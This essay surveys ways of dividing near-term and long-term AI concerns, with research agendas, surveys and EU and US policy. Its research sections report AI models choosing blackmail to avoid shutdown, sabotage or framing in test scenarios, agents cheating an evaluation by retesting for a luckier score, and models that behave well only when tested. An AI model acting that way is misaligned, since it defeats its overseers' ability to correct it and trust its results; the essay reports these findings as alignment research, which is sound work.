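Even that person would have grounds only for deciding where to put their own effort. A court must still hear the case of someone whom a faulty program wrongly refused benefits, and a data-protection office must still carry out its legal duties. Someone refused benefits in 2027 goes without the money that year, whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2060.

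## Other ways to divide AI concerns than near-term and long-term

A biased program for sorting job applications is clearly a near-term problem, and until recently almost everyone would have called the loss of human control over a very capable AI a long-term one. Many other problems fit neither label. A system already in use could have effects that last for decades, and an AI far more capable than today's could arrive within a few years. Researchers have proposed several other ways to sort concerns about AI, often hoping to end the dispute over priorities.

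### Four scales

Prunkl and Whittlestone found that writers who contrasted near-term with long-term issues combined four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, when it affects society, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they could be. On each question, an issue can fall anywhere between the near-term and long-term ends.

Some definitions used one scale for "near-term" and another for "long-term". A 2017 guide to careers in AI policy by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society was already facing, and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. If a much more advanced AI appeared next year, the problems it caused would be both near-term and long-term.

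Only the scales for capability and effects involve time. Prunkl and Whittlestone think certainty and extremity are better understood as reasons for choosing what to work on. These reasons conflict, because anyone who wants to prevent the most extreme outcomes has to accept a good deal of speculation. They suggest this conflict may be a central cause of the divide.

Certainty is also different from probability. Plane crashes are rare, but investigators have studied enough of them to understand the risk well. Nobody has comparable records for loss of control over an AI, so even people who think it likely are relying mostly on argument.

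### Four cases

The table places four problems on the scales. The placements are rough, and people could reasonably dispute several of them.

| Problem | How advanced is the AI? | When do the effects fall? | How certain are they? | How extreme could they be? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | In use now | Now | Well documented | Serious for the people rejected, limited for society |
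| Lasting inequality caused by today's systems | In use now | Over decades | Uncertain | Large |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack in 2026 | In use now | At once | The method is well understood, the worst case is not | From one firm's files to a regional blackout |
| Loss of human control over a very capable system | Well beyond today's | Disputed, from a few years to never | Very uncertain | Up to human extinction |

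The biased hiring tool is at the near end of every scale, and the two-way split handles it well.

Lasting inequality doesn't fit neatly into either the near-term or the long-term category. Suppose lenders and employers use programs that tend to reject people from the same poor districts. Families there earn less and can spend less on education, and the next generation of programs is trained on records of those lower incomes. The technology is ordinary, but much of the harm falls on people who are now children. The problem is therefore near-term when classified by technology but long-term when classified by date. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such questions because neither camp considered them its own.

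Whether this case counts as long-term depends on what "lasting" means. People who worry about extinction usually think in centuries or longer. It is hard to see how a biased lending program could still matter in 2400, after many changes in law and technology. But the harm could easily last for decades, even after the software that started it is gone.

An AI-assisted cyberattack is literally a near-term concern, but that label groups it with the hiring tool. If criminals used an AI agent to shut down a power grid, thousands of people could be in danger the same day. A person who associates "near-term" with moderate harms and "long-term" with disasters would underestimate the danger.

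In 2020, most people would have put loss of control at the far end of all four scales. Forecasters who expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027 now think the danger could begin within a couple of years, though it remains speculative and extreme. So when someone calls loss of control a "long-term risk" in December 2026, they may mean only that it is uncertain and very large.

Prunkl and Whittlestone also used the two time scales to compare research groups. The AI Now Institute in New York worked mostly on the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford worked mostly on the distant effects of AI, from current systems to very advanced ones. Dividing concerns only into near-term and long-term would have hidden its work on the distant effects of current systems.

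### Proposals for bridging the divide

In 2019, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that it was a mistake to treat the two kinds of concern as disconnected. They thought people worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and research directions because these could significantly affect what happens later. People working on current problems could learn from the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on the long term. Problems can also move quickly from one category to the other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job loss as a longer-term concern, and many people now count it as a present harm.

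Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, sorted people into two camps, "presentists" and "futurists", whereas the four scales sort problems. Baum traced part of the camps' disagreement to a principle they share, that all lives count equally. By that principle, racial bias in criminal sentencing is plainly wrong. But future lives count too, and because there could be vastly more of them, some futurists conclude that preventing a catastrophe matters far more than correcting the bias.

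Baum proposed a different division, between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Presentists and futurists could then work together as societalists. They could study how to prevent unintended harm from any AI system, bring people with technical knowledge into government, and persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work.

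These are sensible joint projects, but the division between societalists and intellectualists does not separate people very well. The leading AI companies all say they are building AI for the benefit of humanity, so few of their staff would admit to being intellectualists. Baum also accepted that societalists would keep disagreeing about which effects deserve most attention, which was most of the original dispute.

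Two years later, Baum (2020), in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, looked for common ground in the period between the horizons. Near-term AI is defined as anything that already exists or that engineers can build without a research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI is everything in between. None of these definitions includes a date, so long-term AI could arrive soon. Near-term AI could also remain in use for thirty years, for example as targeting software installed today in the B-52 bomber, which is due to fly into the 2050s.

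Baum hypothesized that some part of the middle period would matter to both camps. The alternative was a "dead zone" of technology too speculative for presentists and too tame for futurists. Autonomous weapons are a good example of this shared interest. Presentists worry that such weapons cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians, though medium-term systems might be able to. Futurists worry that competition over weapons could feed a race to build general AI.

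The evidence for the hypothesis was mixed. Baum found the best support in the institutions that govern AI, since these tend to last. The United Nations' climate panel, for example, was founded in 1988 and still operates. For companies, much depended on whether research towards general AI would make money along the way, which Baum left open. That research has since brought the leading companies a great deal of revenue, so the commercial pressures on today's products also affect the development of general AI, as the hypothesis suggests.

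Short timelines also help the hypothesis because Baum expected a longer middle period to bring more change and so a larger dead zone. If general AI is four years away, today's companies and technical methods will probably still be in place when it arrives. But the two camps would also have only four years to use their common ground.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, mention Stix and Maas's more modest 2021 suggestion that the two camps cooperate on the few measures both already want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on some military uses of AI, and leave their deeper differences unresolved.

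Constitutional lawyers call it an incompletely theorized agreement when people accept a rule without settling the reason for it. Countries with very different philosophies did this when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In AI, two people may support the same limits on the release of a powerful model, one because criminals could use it to spread false information this year, and the other because the limits would set a precedent for much more dangerous models.

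Such an agreement can fail when circumstances change. If the model turned out to be useless to criminals, the first person would want to lift the limits and the second would not. An agreement can also be too vague to matter. Almost everyone can agree that companies should develop AI responsibly, but that commits nobody to anything. A rule that a product must pass certain named tests before sale is harder to agree on but much more useful.

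Sætra and Danaher recommend charting AI risks by likelihood and impact, as companies do for ordinary business risks. They tentatively rate bias as extremely likely with a lower impact, and extinction caused by a runaway AI as unlikely with a very high impact. They compare this to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while preparing for changes that threaten its whole business, and whose managers would not normally think they had to choose between the two.

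The chart leaves out dates, which makes it useful when people disagree about timelines. But likelihood always refers to some period, so people would have to agree on the period before placing a risk on the chart.

### Catastrophe that builds up from smaller harms

Many of these proposals still separate bias, surveillance and fraud from catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that such problems could cause a catastrophe. In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, a superintelligent system brings about a sudden disaster. In the alternative, accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

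Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot because they no longer trust official information. Governments are too busy with crises at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

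The damage in this scenario comes from connections between parts of society, so no single AI system has to be superintelligent. Trouble in one part spreads to others and returns in a worse form, as when surveillance provokes resistance and governments respond with more surveillance. After enough of this, a fairly small shock can cause a large and sudden change.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that quickly became global. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that they become permanent, because economies and supply chains largely recovered. The 2040 story describes a possible route to catastrophe but gives no probability for it.

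Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would interact. Kasirzadeh agrees that the interactions are complex but sees this as a reason to monitor the connections and look for early signs of instability. Researchers have not yet established which signs to look for, and Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test and refine the idea.

If accumulative risk is real, it exposes a weakness in both the four scales and the simple split. Both rate each problem separately, but how extreme a cyberattack is depends partly on the society it hits. The same blackout might disrupt a stable country for a week but push a divided one into civil conflict. Kasirzadeh says that some social risks have no implications for extinction, and a biased hiring tool would be wrong even if it had none.

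### Do the two research communities match the two horizons?

People often assume that near-term and long-term concerns belong to two different groups of researchers. The AI ethics community studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of algorithms. The AI safety community studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, and includes most of those who worry about human extinction.

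Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers published at twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. About 45 per cent of these had only safety keywords, 46 per cent had only ethics keywords, and the remaining 9.5 per cent had both. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors in the same way and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

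They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors from the same community, compared with roughly half if the labels made no difference to who worked with whom. But the method exaggerates the gap. Two people who write a paper together share its keywords, which help to determine both their labels, so co-authors tend to get the same label automatically. The figure also doesn't show how many people do both kinds of work. By the study's count, 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record.

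The other measurements suggest a milder separation. Roytburg and Miller could connect 16.9 per cent of pairs with one author from each community through a chain of at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the community labels at random. But the figure for pairs of ethics authors was only 15.0 per cent, so ethics researchers were slightly less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

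The study also describes the links between the communities as fragile, because 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains that crossed the divide. The figure was 86.4 per cent when the community labels were assigned at random, so nearly all of that concentration comes from a few researchers having a great many co-authors.

Whatever its size, the gap is a poor measure of the divide between near-term and long-term horizons. The safety keywords include "existential risk", but also "jailbreaking" (getting a chatbot to break its rules) and "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that an AI will read), which are both problems with systems on sale today. In their instructions to the language model, Roytburg and Miller's example of safety research was a method for making language models produce less harmful content, and their example of ethics research was an analysis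 of gender bias in hiring algorithms. Both examples are near-term on all four scales, though they belong to different communities.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found a similar mixture in 3,555 papers from the two fields. Only safety researchers studied catastrophic risk and life after general AI, which fits the split between near-term and long-term concerns. But they were also the only ones who studied technical bugs and attacks that plant hidden faults in a model. Both fields studied how to explain an AI's decisions, how to test AI systems properly and how to teach them human values.

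Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and checked a sample of the scores by hand. Only 32 papers attacked the other side's whole approach, while 59 tried to connect the two sides' problems and 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without connecting them. They classed 95.4 per cent of the papers as disengaged. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scores don't show whether an omission was deliberate. A paper on blurred camera images that never mentions fairness counts as disengaged, though the engineer who wrote it may have had no reason to mention fairness. The result shows that open hostility is rare in research papers.

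### The case for keeping the simple split

The two-way split is easy to use. A journalist or a member of parliament can ask whether something is already happening and get a one-sentence answer. The four scales require four judgements, and even if each had only a near and a far end, they would allow sixteen combinations, whose meanings few people would remember.

The scales also tend to correlate. Extreme effects usually require more advanced AI, which is harder to be certain about. When general AI seemed decades away, "long-term" was a fair label for concerns about the extreme, uncertain effects of advanced AI.

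A more serious defence is that the split marks real disagreements, which attempts to bridge it can hide. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes a debate that keeps returning to differences in values, standards and ideas of what counts as evidence. Some people prioritise those who are worst off today, while others give equal weight to future generations. Some want documented cases before they act, while others think it would be absurd to wait for them when the risk is a catastrophe.

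Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour joint work on shared problems, but they warn that merging the two communities might be undesirable, because separate groups can pursue ideas that a forced compromise would dilute. They also describe conferences where the two sides share a platform and avoid every difficult question. A government that relied on the apparent unity at such an event could be badly misinformed about what researchers think.

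Some critics reject the idea of common ground. Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender, who said that people focused on extinction were "not natural allies" of those working on current harms. Critics who think talk of extinction serves powerful companies object to treating extinction as an ordinary risk, so placing it on a chart of likelihood and impact will not settle the matter for them.

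These disagreements are a good reason to acknowledge that people want different things, but a weaker reason to keep labels based on time, because a new forecast can change who disagrees with whom. When an AI catastrophe seemed a century away, its victims would have been people not yet born, so the dispute was partly about how much future generations matter. If it could happen in 2030, most of its victims are alive now. Someone who cares only about people living today then has a strong reason to take it seriously, if they accept the evidence that it could happen. People would still disagree about that evidence, which is a dispute that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" don't describe.

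## What each horizon implies for research

By 2015 each horizon had its own list of research problems. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out short-term and long-term priorities in separate halves. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its agenda.

The short-term half began with economics and law. Russell and colleagues wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and lawyers to work out who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They also listed privacy and autonomous weapons. The rest was computer science, under four headings:

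- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity means making sure that a system that meets them does nothing unwanted.
- Security means stopping outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

Verification is not enough, because a machine can meet a requirement that is itself mistaken. If a robot vacuum cleaner is told to pick up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and pick up the same dirt again and again, and an engineer could still prove that it meets its requirement.

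The long-term half applied the same four headings to systems that could learn as broadly as people and outdo them at most cognitive tasks. Verification now included proving properties of a program that rewrites itself, which is hard because a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel limits what a formal system can prove about systems like itself. Validity included giving a machine human values that nobody can fully write down, and stopping it from seizing control of the signal that rewards it. For security, the agenda proposed "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Control covered machines that resist being switched off, gather resources or rapidly improve themselves.

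Russell and colleagues justified the long-term half by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably not burn down. Their argument required only a more than negligible chance of success in building such systems. It is a good argument for a modest investment, but a funder can't use it to decide how much to give each half.

### Long-term items that became everyday work

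Companies now work on much of the long-term list using models they already sell. In May 2026, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues) described how Anthropic had tried to stop its Claude models from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down, which some had done in fictional test scenarios. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that they had used AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. Their work covers five of the 2015 problems.

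| Long-term problem in 2015 | Work on language models in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Giving a machine human values | Anthropic trains Claude on a "constitution", a document about how it should behave and why |
| Machines that manipulate their reward | Researchers test for "reward hacking", where a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Machines that resist being switched off | Anthropic tests whether a model will use blackmail to prevent it |
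| Machines that gather power | Researchers count harmful grabs for power in text-adventure games |
| Containers for untrusted systems | Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep test data out of their agents' reach |

The AAAI (2025) report on the future of AI research, from the main American association for the field, notes that five years earlier most AI researchers "would have laughed" at the idea of steering a leading system in plain English. Anthropic has since done so with instructions such as asking for the answer that sounded most like a peaceful and wise person. The report also calls current methods extremely brittle.

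Proofs about self-rewriting programs have not become routine in the same way. Companies mostly judge their models by trying them out, because a proof would need a formal definition of a good answer and nobody has one. Other problems became part of daily work once language models could use tools and pursue a goal over many steps, which did not require a system that meets the stricter definitions of general AI.

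### Known settings and open-ended ones

Over a ten-year horizon, the developer of a specialist system knows a good deal about where people will use it. If the system reads chest X-rays, the developer knows what kind of images it will be given, and doctors can often establish later whether it was right. The most useful research is therefore on whether it stays accurate with another hospital's scanners, works equally well for different groups of patients and keeps their records private.

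Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) wrote an agenda of this kind, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. They set general AI aside after a brief discussion and concentrated on fields such as healthcare and education. For high-stakes uses, they recommended randomised controlled trials before wide release and monitoring afterwards to check that a product works as promised and causes no unexpected harm. They also proposed 18 concrete milestones for researchers.

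Nobody can list every situation a general AI will meet, so its developers cannot test them all. They need its aims to match their own so that it behaves well in cases they never thought of. They also want to understand its internal workings, because a system that can detect when it is being tested might behave well only during tests. And they need ways to judge work that people cannot check. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, but it cannot check a plan to reform a hospital this way.

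Researchers can study how a person might supervise a machine that knows more than they do now, by having a weak AI model supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to a group of AI agents, which outperformed human researchers.

General-purpose systems make it harder to separate the two agendas. A chatbot that answers medical questions needs the fairness checks and trials of a specialist product, but a two-year trial may finish after the company has replaced the model. A hospital using the chatbot would then need some reason to believe the results still apply to the new model, a problem that researchers on general AI already face.

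### Whether good behaviour carries over to new situations

Nearly all of the safety training for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, which had been enough while people mainly used the models for chatting. Anthropic discovered the problem when testers gave the models tools and a goal, and some of them resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had left a gap, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned from the internet, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

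The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The team measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
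| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with discussion | 85 million | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice examples are the most interesting because they differ so much from the test. The user faces the dilemma, while the AI only discusses it and has nothing to gain. Yet these examples worked as well as 28 times as much text about situations close to the test. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to better fit the constitution, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

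More seriously, training on cases like the test can hide bad behaviour from the test while leaving most of it in place. It lowered the test score without reducing bad behaviour in a separate set of automated audits, where the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like cases, and the model then almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

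Documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, also helped, cutting the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical later training could end up with different values, depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand.

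This is fairly good evidence that near-term work can help with long-term problems. Giving sensible advice is an everyday use of a chatbot, while a machine's resistance to shutdown was on the long-term list in 2015. But Kutasov and colleagues mainly tested small and medium-sized models, and a model may behave differently in fiction than in a real company. They do not think their methods would prevent reward hacking if other parts of the training encouraged it, and they still consider aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

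The benefit also passed between two uses of the same kind of model. Nothing in these experiments would make an X-ray program fairer, since that depends on whose X-rays it learned from. So the agendas overlap mostly because companies build general-purpose systems. If AI had developed as separate specialist products, much less would carry over from one agenda to the other.

### AI agents that correct measurable failures

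The ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose come from both agendas. Social bias, privacy violations and invented facts are present harms, while deception, power seeking and reward hacking were long-term worries. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods and tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour.

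The score for each test was the share of the remaining gap that a method closed:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that rose from 40 to 70 per cent would have closed half of its gap to 100 per cent. The researchers combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only some of the tests.

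For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a test that the agents had never seen. The gains generally held up in open-ended conversations with an AI auditor and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents worked on only one test, though, the improvement did not carry over, which agrees with Anthropic's finding about blackmail. For both old and new kinds of failure, training against one narrow test mostly teaches a model to pass that test.

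The agents also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which people made proposals. The comparison was uneven, because the people had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas each winning method was the best of roughly 150. The retrained models also scored lower on following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of the failures. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the test could not detect drops smaller than about 11 points. A company that used these methods to reduce privacy violations might therefore get a less useful assistant.

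Another experiment came closer to the long-term problem of a weaker model correcting a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released. Because the gap in ability was small, the experiment shows little about whether a model could correct a much stronger one.

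All of this depended on having something to measure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if agents take over alignment research, they could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent retested the same model hoping for a luckier score, and one agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". People can catch that kind of cheating when a score should be repeatable, but they are much less likely to notice a bad argument about whether a future system will stay under control.

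### Ord's case for a portfolio

Work that carries over between horizons makes it easier to serve both, but researchers still have to choose between one-year and ten-year projects. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues that people who are unsure when AI will transform the world should divide their collective effort between preparing for early and late dates, much as investors spread their money. He thinks people who worry about AI have neglected slow projects, such as doing a doctorate, founding a research field or writing a book.

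Ord had once ruled out writing another book because he thought the critical moment was too close. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting the time to plan, write, publish and find readers. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book's expected value is about 80 per cent of what it would be without a deadline.

To vary the example, call the chance of transformative AI within five years p and the project's delay d years. If the yearly hazard is constant, the share of its value that the project keeps is

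(1 − p)^(d/5).

| Chance within five years | Pays off in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 91% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 50% | 76% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 53% | 20% | 4% | under 1% |

Suppose a researcher must choose between a two-year project and a five-year one. At Ord's 20 per cent, the five-year project is the better choice if, without a deadline, it would be worth at least 1.14 times as much as the two-year one (91 divided by 80). At 80 per cent, it would have to be worth about 2.6 times as much. Ord thinks a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that a best option that takes five to ten years remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

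The calculation assumes that a project is worth nothing until it pays off, and nothing if AI arrives first. Many slow projects produce something of value earlier, since a doctoral student can publish useful results in the second year. The result of the calculation also depends heavily on the forecast. Under the AI Futures Project's November figures, which assume no deliberate slowdown, any project that pays off only after 2027 would lose between 35 and 65 per cent of its value.

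A later arrival date also changes which research subjects are most useful. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, it will probably come from today's companies and resemble today's models. By 2035, Ord points out, other companies may lead and the core technology may have changed, so a safety technique that depends on the details of current language models could be useless. Foundational research is more likely to be useful in that case, though this is still uncertain. For example, of the long-term problems in the 2015 agenda, resistance to shutdown became practically relevant within about ten years, but proofs about self-rewriting programs have not yet.

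### Extra weight for an early arrival

One reply to Ord is that probability is the wrong measure, because people would be less prepared for an early arrival, which might therefore be much more dangerous. That would make work that is ready in time more valuable. Ord accepts much of this. He recommends that governments and academics prepare for early arrival more than its probability alone would justify. He adds that work on AI safety is worth more now because fewer people are doing it than will be later.

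The reply can change the answer considerably. Suppose that a given amount of work does k times as much good if AI arrives within five years as it does if AI arrives later. The later cases then account for

(1 − p) / (1 − p + kp)

of the good that a researcher could do. With p at 20 per cent and k at 1, that is the 80 per cent in Ord's example. If k is 2 it falls to 67 per cent, and if k is 4 it falls to 50. For someone who puts p at 50 per cent, a k of 4 leaves only 20 per cent for the later cases.

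Nobody has measured k, and it varies from person to person, because a greater danger does not raise it for someone who could not finish anything useful in time. It is probably high for someone who can test next year's models and low for someone skilled at building institutions. This is a reason to divide the work between people rather than have each person split their time in proportion to the probabilities.

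Ord suspects that specialists in the dangers of advanced AI are now betting on its early arrival rather than just hedging against it, though he admits he cannot see all their work. He wrote before METR's report led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Someone convinced by that report could accept his whole method and still put most of their effort into the next two years.

### What researchers say they want

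For its 2025 report, AAAI surveyed 475 people, two-thirds of them in universities and about half in North America. Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 56 per cent thought that people working on short-term ethical concerns should coordinate better with those doing long-term, more speculative research. Misinformation (75 per cent) and privacy (59 per cent) were the ethical challenges this group most often called pressing. Respondents could choose which topics to answer on, and the published percentages are consistent with about 160 people answering these questions, so the results mainly reflect the views of people already interested in the subject.

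In a forum post about the survey, van der Weij highlighted that 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI. Seventy-seven per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 per cent preferred pursuing general AI directly. They answered before the mathematical proofs of 2026. Those who doubted scaling did not necessarily expect general AI to arrive late, because they could have expected a new method soon.

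In another survey of AI researchers, reported by Tech Brew (2025), 51 per cent thought AI research would inevitably lead to general AI, while 24 per cent disagreed. Four in ten said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 per cent said it should. The survey mentioned no date, so researchers who thought general AI was inevitable might have expected it in 2030 or in 2130.

Influential researchers have moved away from separate lists. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 agenda, also co-chaired the chapter on ethics and safety in the AAAI report. The chapter describes near-term and long-term risks as increasingly interconnected, and calls it misleading to think ethics researchers are concerned only with immediate harms and safety researchers only with future ones.

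*Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz and colleagues, 2024) lists ten priorities that span near-term and long-term work, without giving a date for any of them. It calls for research into why AI abilities sometimes improve suddenly, more work on fairness and reliability, and long-term studies of subtle effects such as emotional dependence on AI companions. To prepare for catastrophes, it recommends simulating threats such as AI-designed pathogens.

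The agreement between these documents is weaker evidence of a consensus than it looks, because three of the four people who wrote the 2024 list were also on the AAAI panel. Horvitz and colleagues acknowledged that the list's ten recommendations were broad, and they left open the hardest question, which is how to rank them. A foundation that could fund only five would have to choose for itself.

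## What each horizon implies for public policy

In October 2016 the US government used the split between specialist and general AI to decide what its agencies should do. The National Science and Technology Council's White House report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt mainly with specialist systems such as drones and self-driving cars. The council thought general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called human-level machines "very unlikely" in the next 20 years.

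The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. This is a better argument than distance alone. It said the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to address existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some research on the longer-term ones.

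The promise of research pleased some of the people most worried about superintelligence. MIRI, a research institute devoted to the subject, called the result "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). But Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a passage that compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing, and suggested the evolution of the human brain as a better comparison.

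The council's forecast that human-level AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years did not fit its own evidence very well. It cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents gave human-level AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, an even chance within the 24 years to 2040 implies about 44 per cent within 20. A chance that rises over time would give a lower figure, but hardly one low enough to call "very unlikely". The council called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, and noted that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead had rarely done better than a coin flip. That is a good reason to distrust the survey's estimate, but it applies equally to the council's own forecast.

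It did recommend watching for signs that general AI was getting closer. Researchers had suggested three kinds of milestone. The first was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. The second was a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. The third was transfer learning, in which a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish can use that knowledge to pick up Chinese and French, or to write poetry in Russian. Language models have since passed the second and third milestones, but no one sells a robot that can clean a house that well.

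The claim that both horizons call for the same policies is much weaker now that companies sell general-purpose models, though it was reasonable before. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon does not help a person wrongly refused a loan by a credit-scoring program, and governments have begun to write separate rules for the two problems.

### From 2050 to "next year"

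Nine years later, on 20 May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled the negotiations over the current EU budget. "We thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050," she said, adding that the Commission now expected this "already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

The text republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, shows that she was arguing about budgets, not AI law. Officials had designed the budget in 2019 and 2020 and committed 90 per cent of it in advance, with less than 4 per cent in flexible funds. AI was her example of something they had not foreseen.

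More than 70 scientists asked the European Commission's president to retract her comment about AI, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from technology companies and wanted her to seek impartial evidence. By November, more than 200 had signed the request. In *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) complained that the Commission was relying on the views of American chief executives and basing policy on speculation.

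The critics were right that she gave no definition and no evidence. "Approach human reasoning" could describe almost anything from a good exam result to general AI. AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, so in mathematics her forecast now looks too cautious. But the case for a flexible budget depended only on the observation that officials had been very unsure in 2019 and would be unsure again when they planned the next seven years.

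In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) defined general AI as systems that match or exceed people at most economically useful cognitive work. They judged 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for its arrival, and thought it could come earlier. The next EU budget, due to run from 2028 to 2034, would cover about half of that window. They found Europe poorly prepared, with about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Their main recommendation was that the Commission's president order a report on how to prepare. A sceptic could support that, since a report costs little and its conclusion might be that general AI is far away.

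### European rules for uses and for models

European law already treats specialist and general-purpose AI differently. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, sorted systems by use and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those rules during negotiations that were still going on when ChatGPT appeared. The Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. In July 2026 an amendment postponed some of these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

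| Part of the Act | Examples | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Scoring citizens on their social behaviour | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | The models behind chatbots | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses | Hiring, credit scoring, policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
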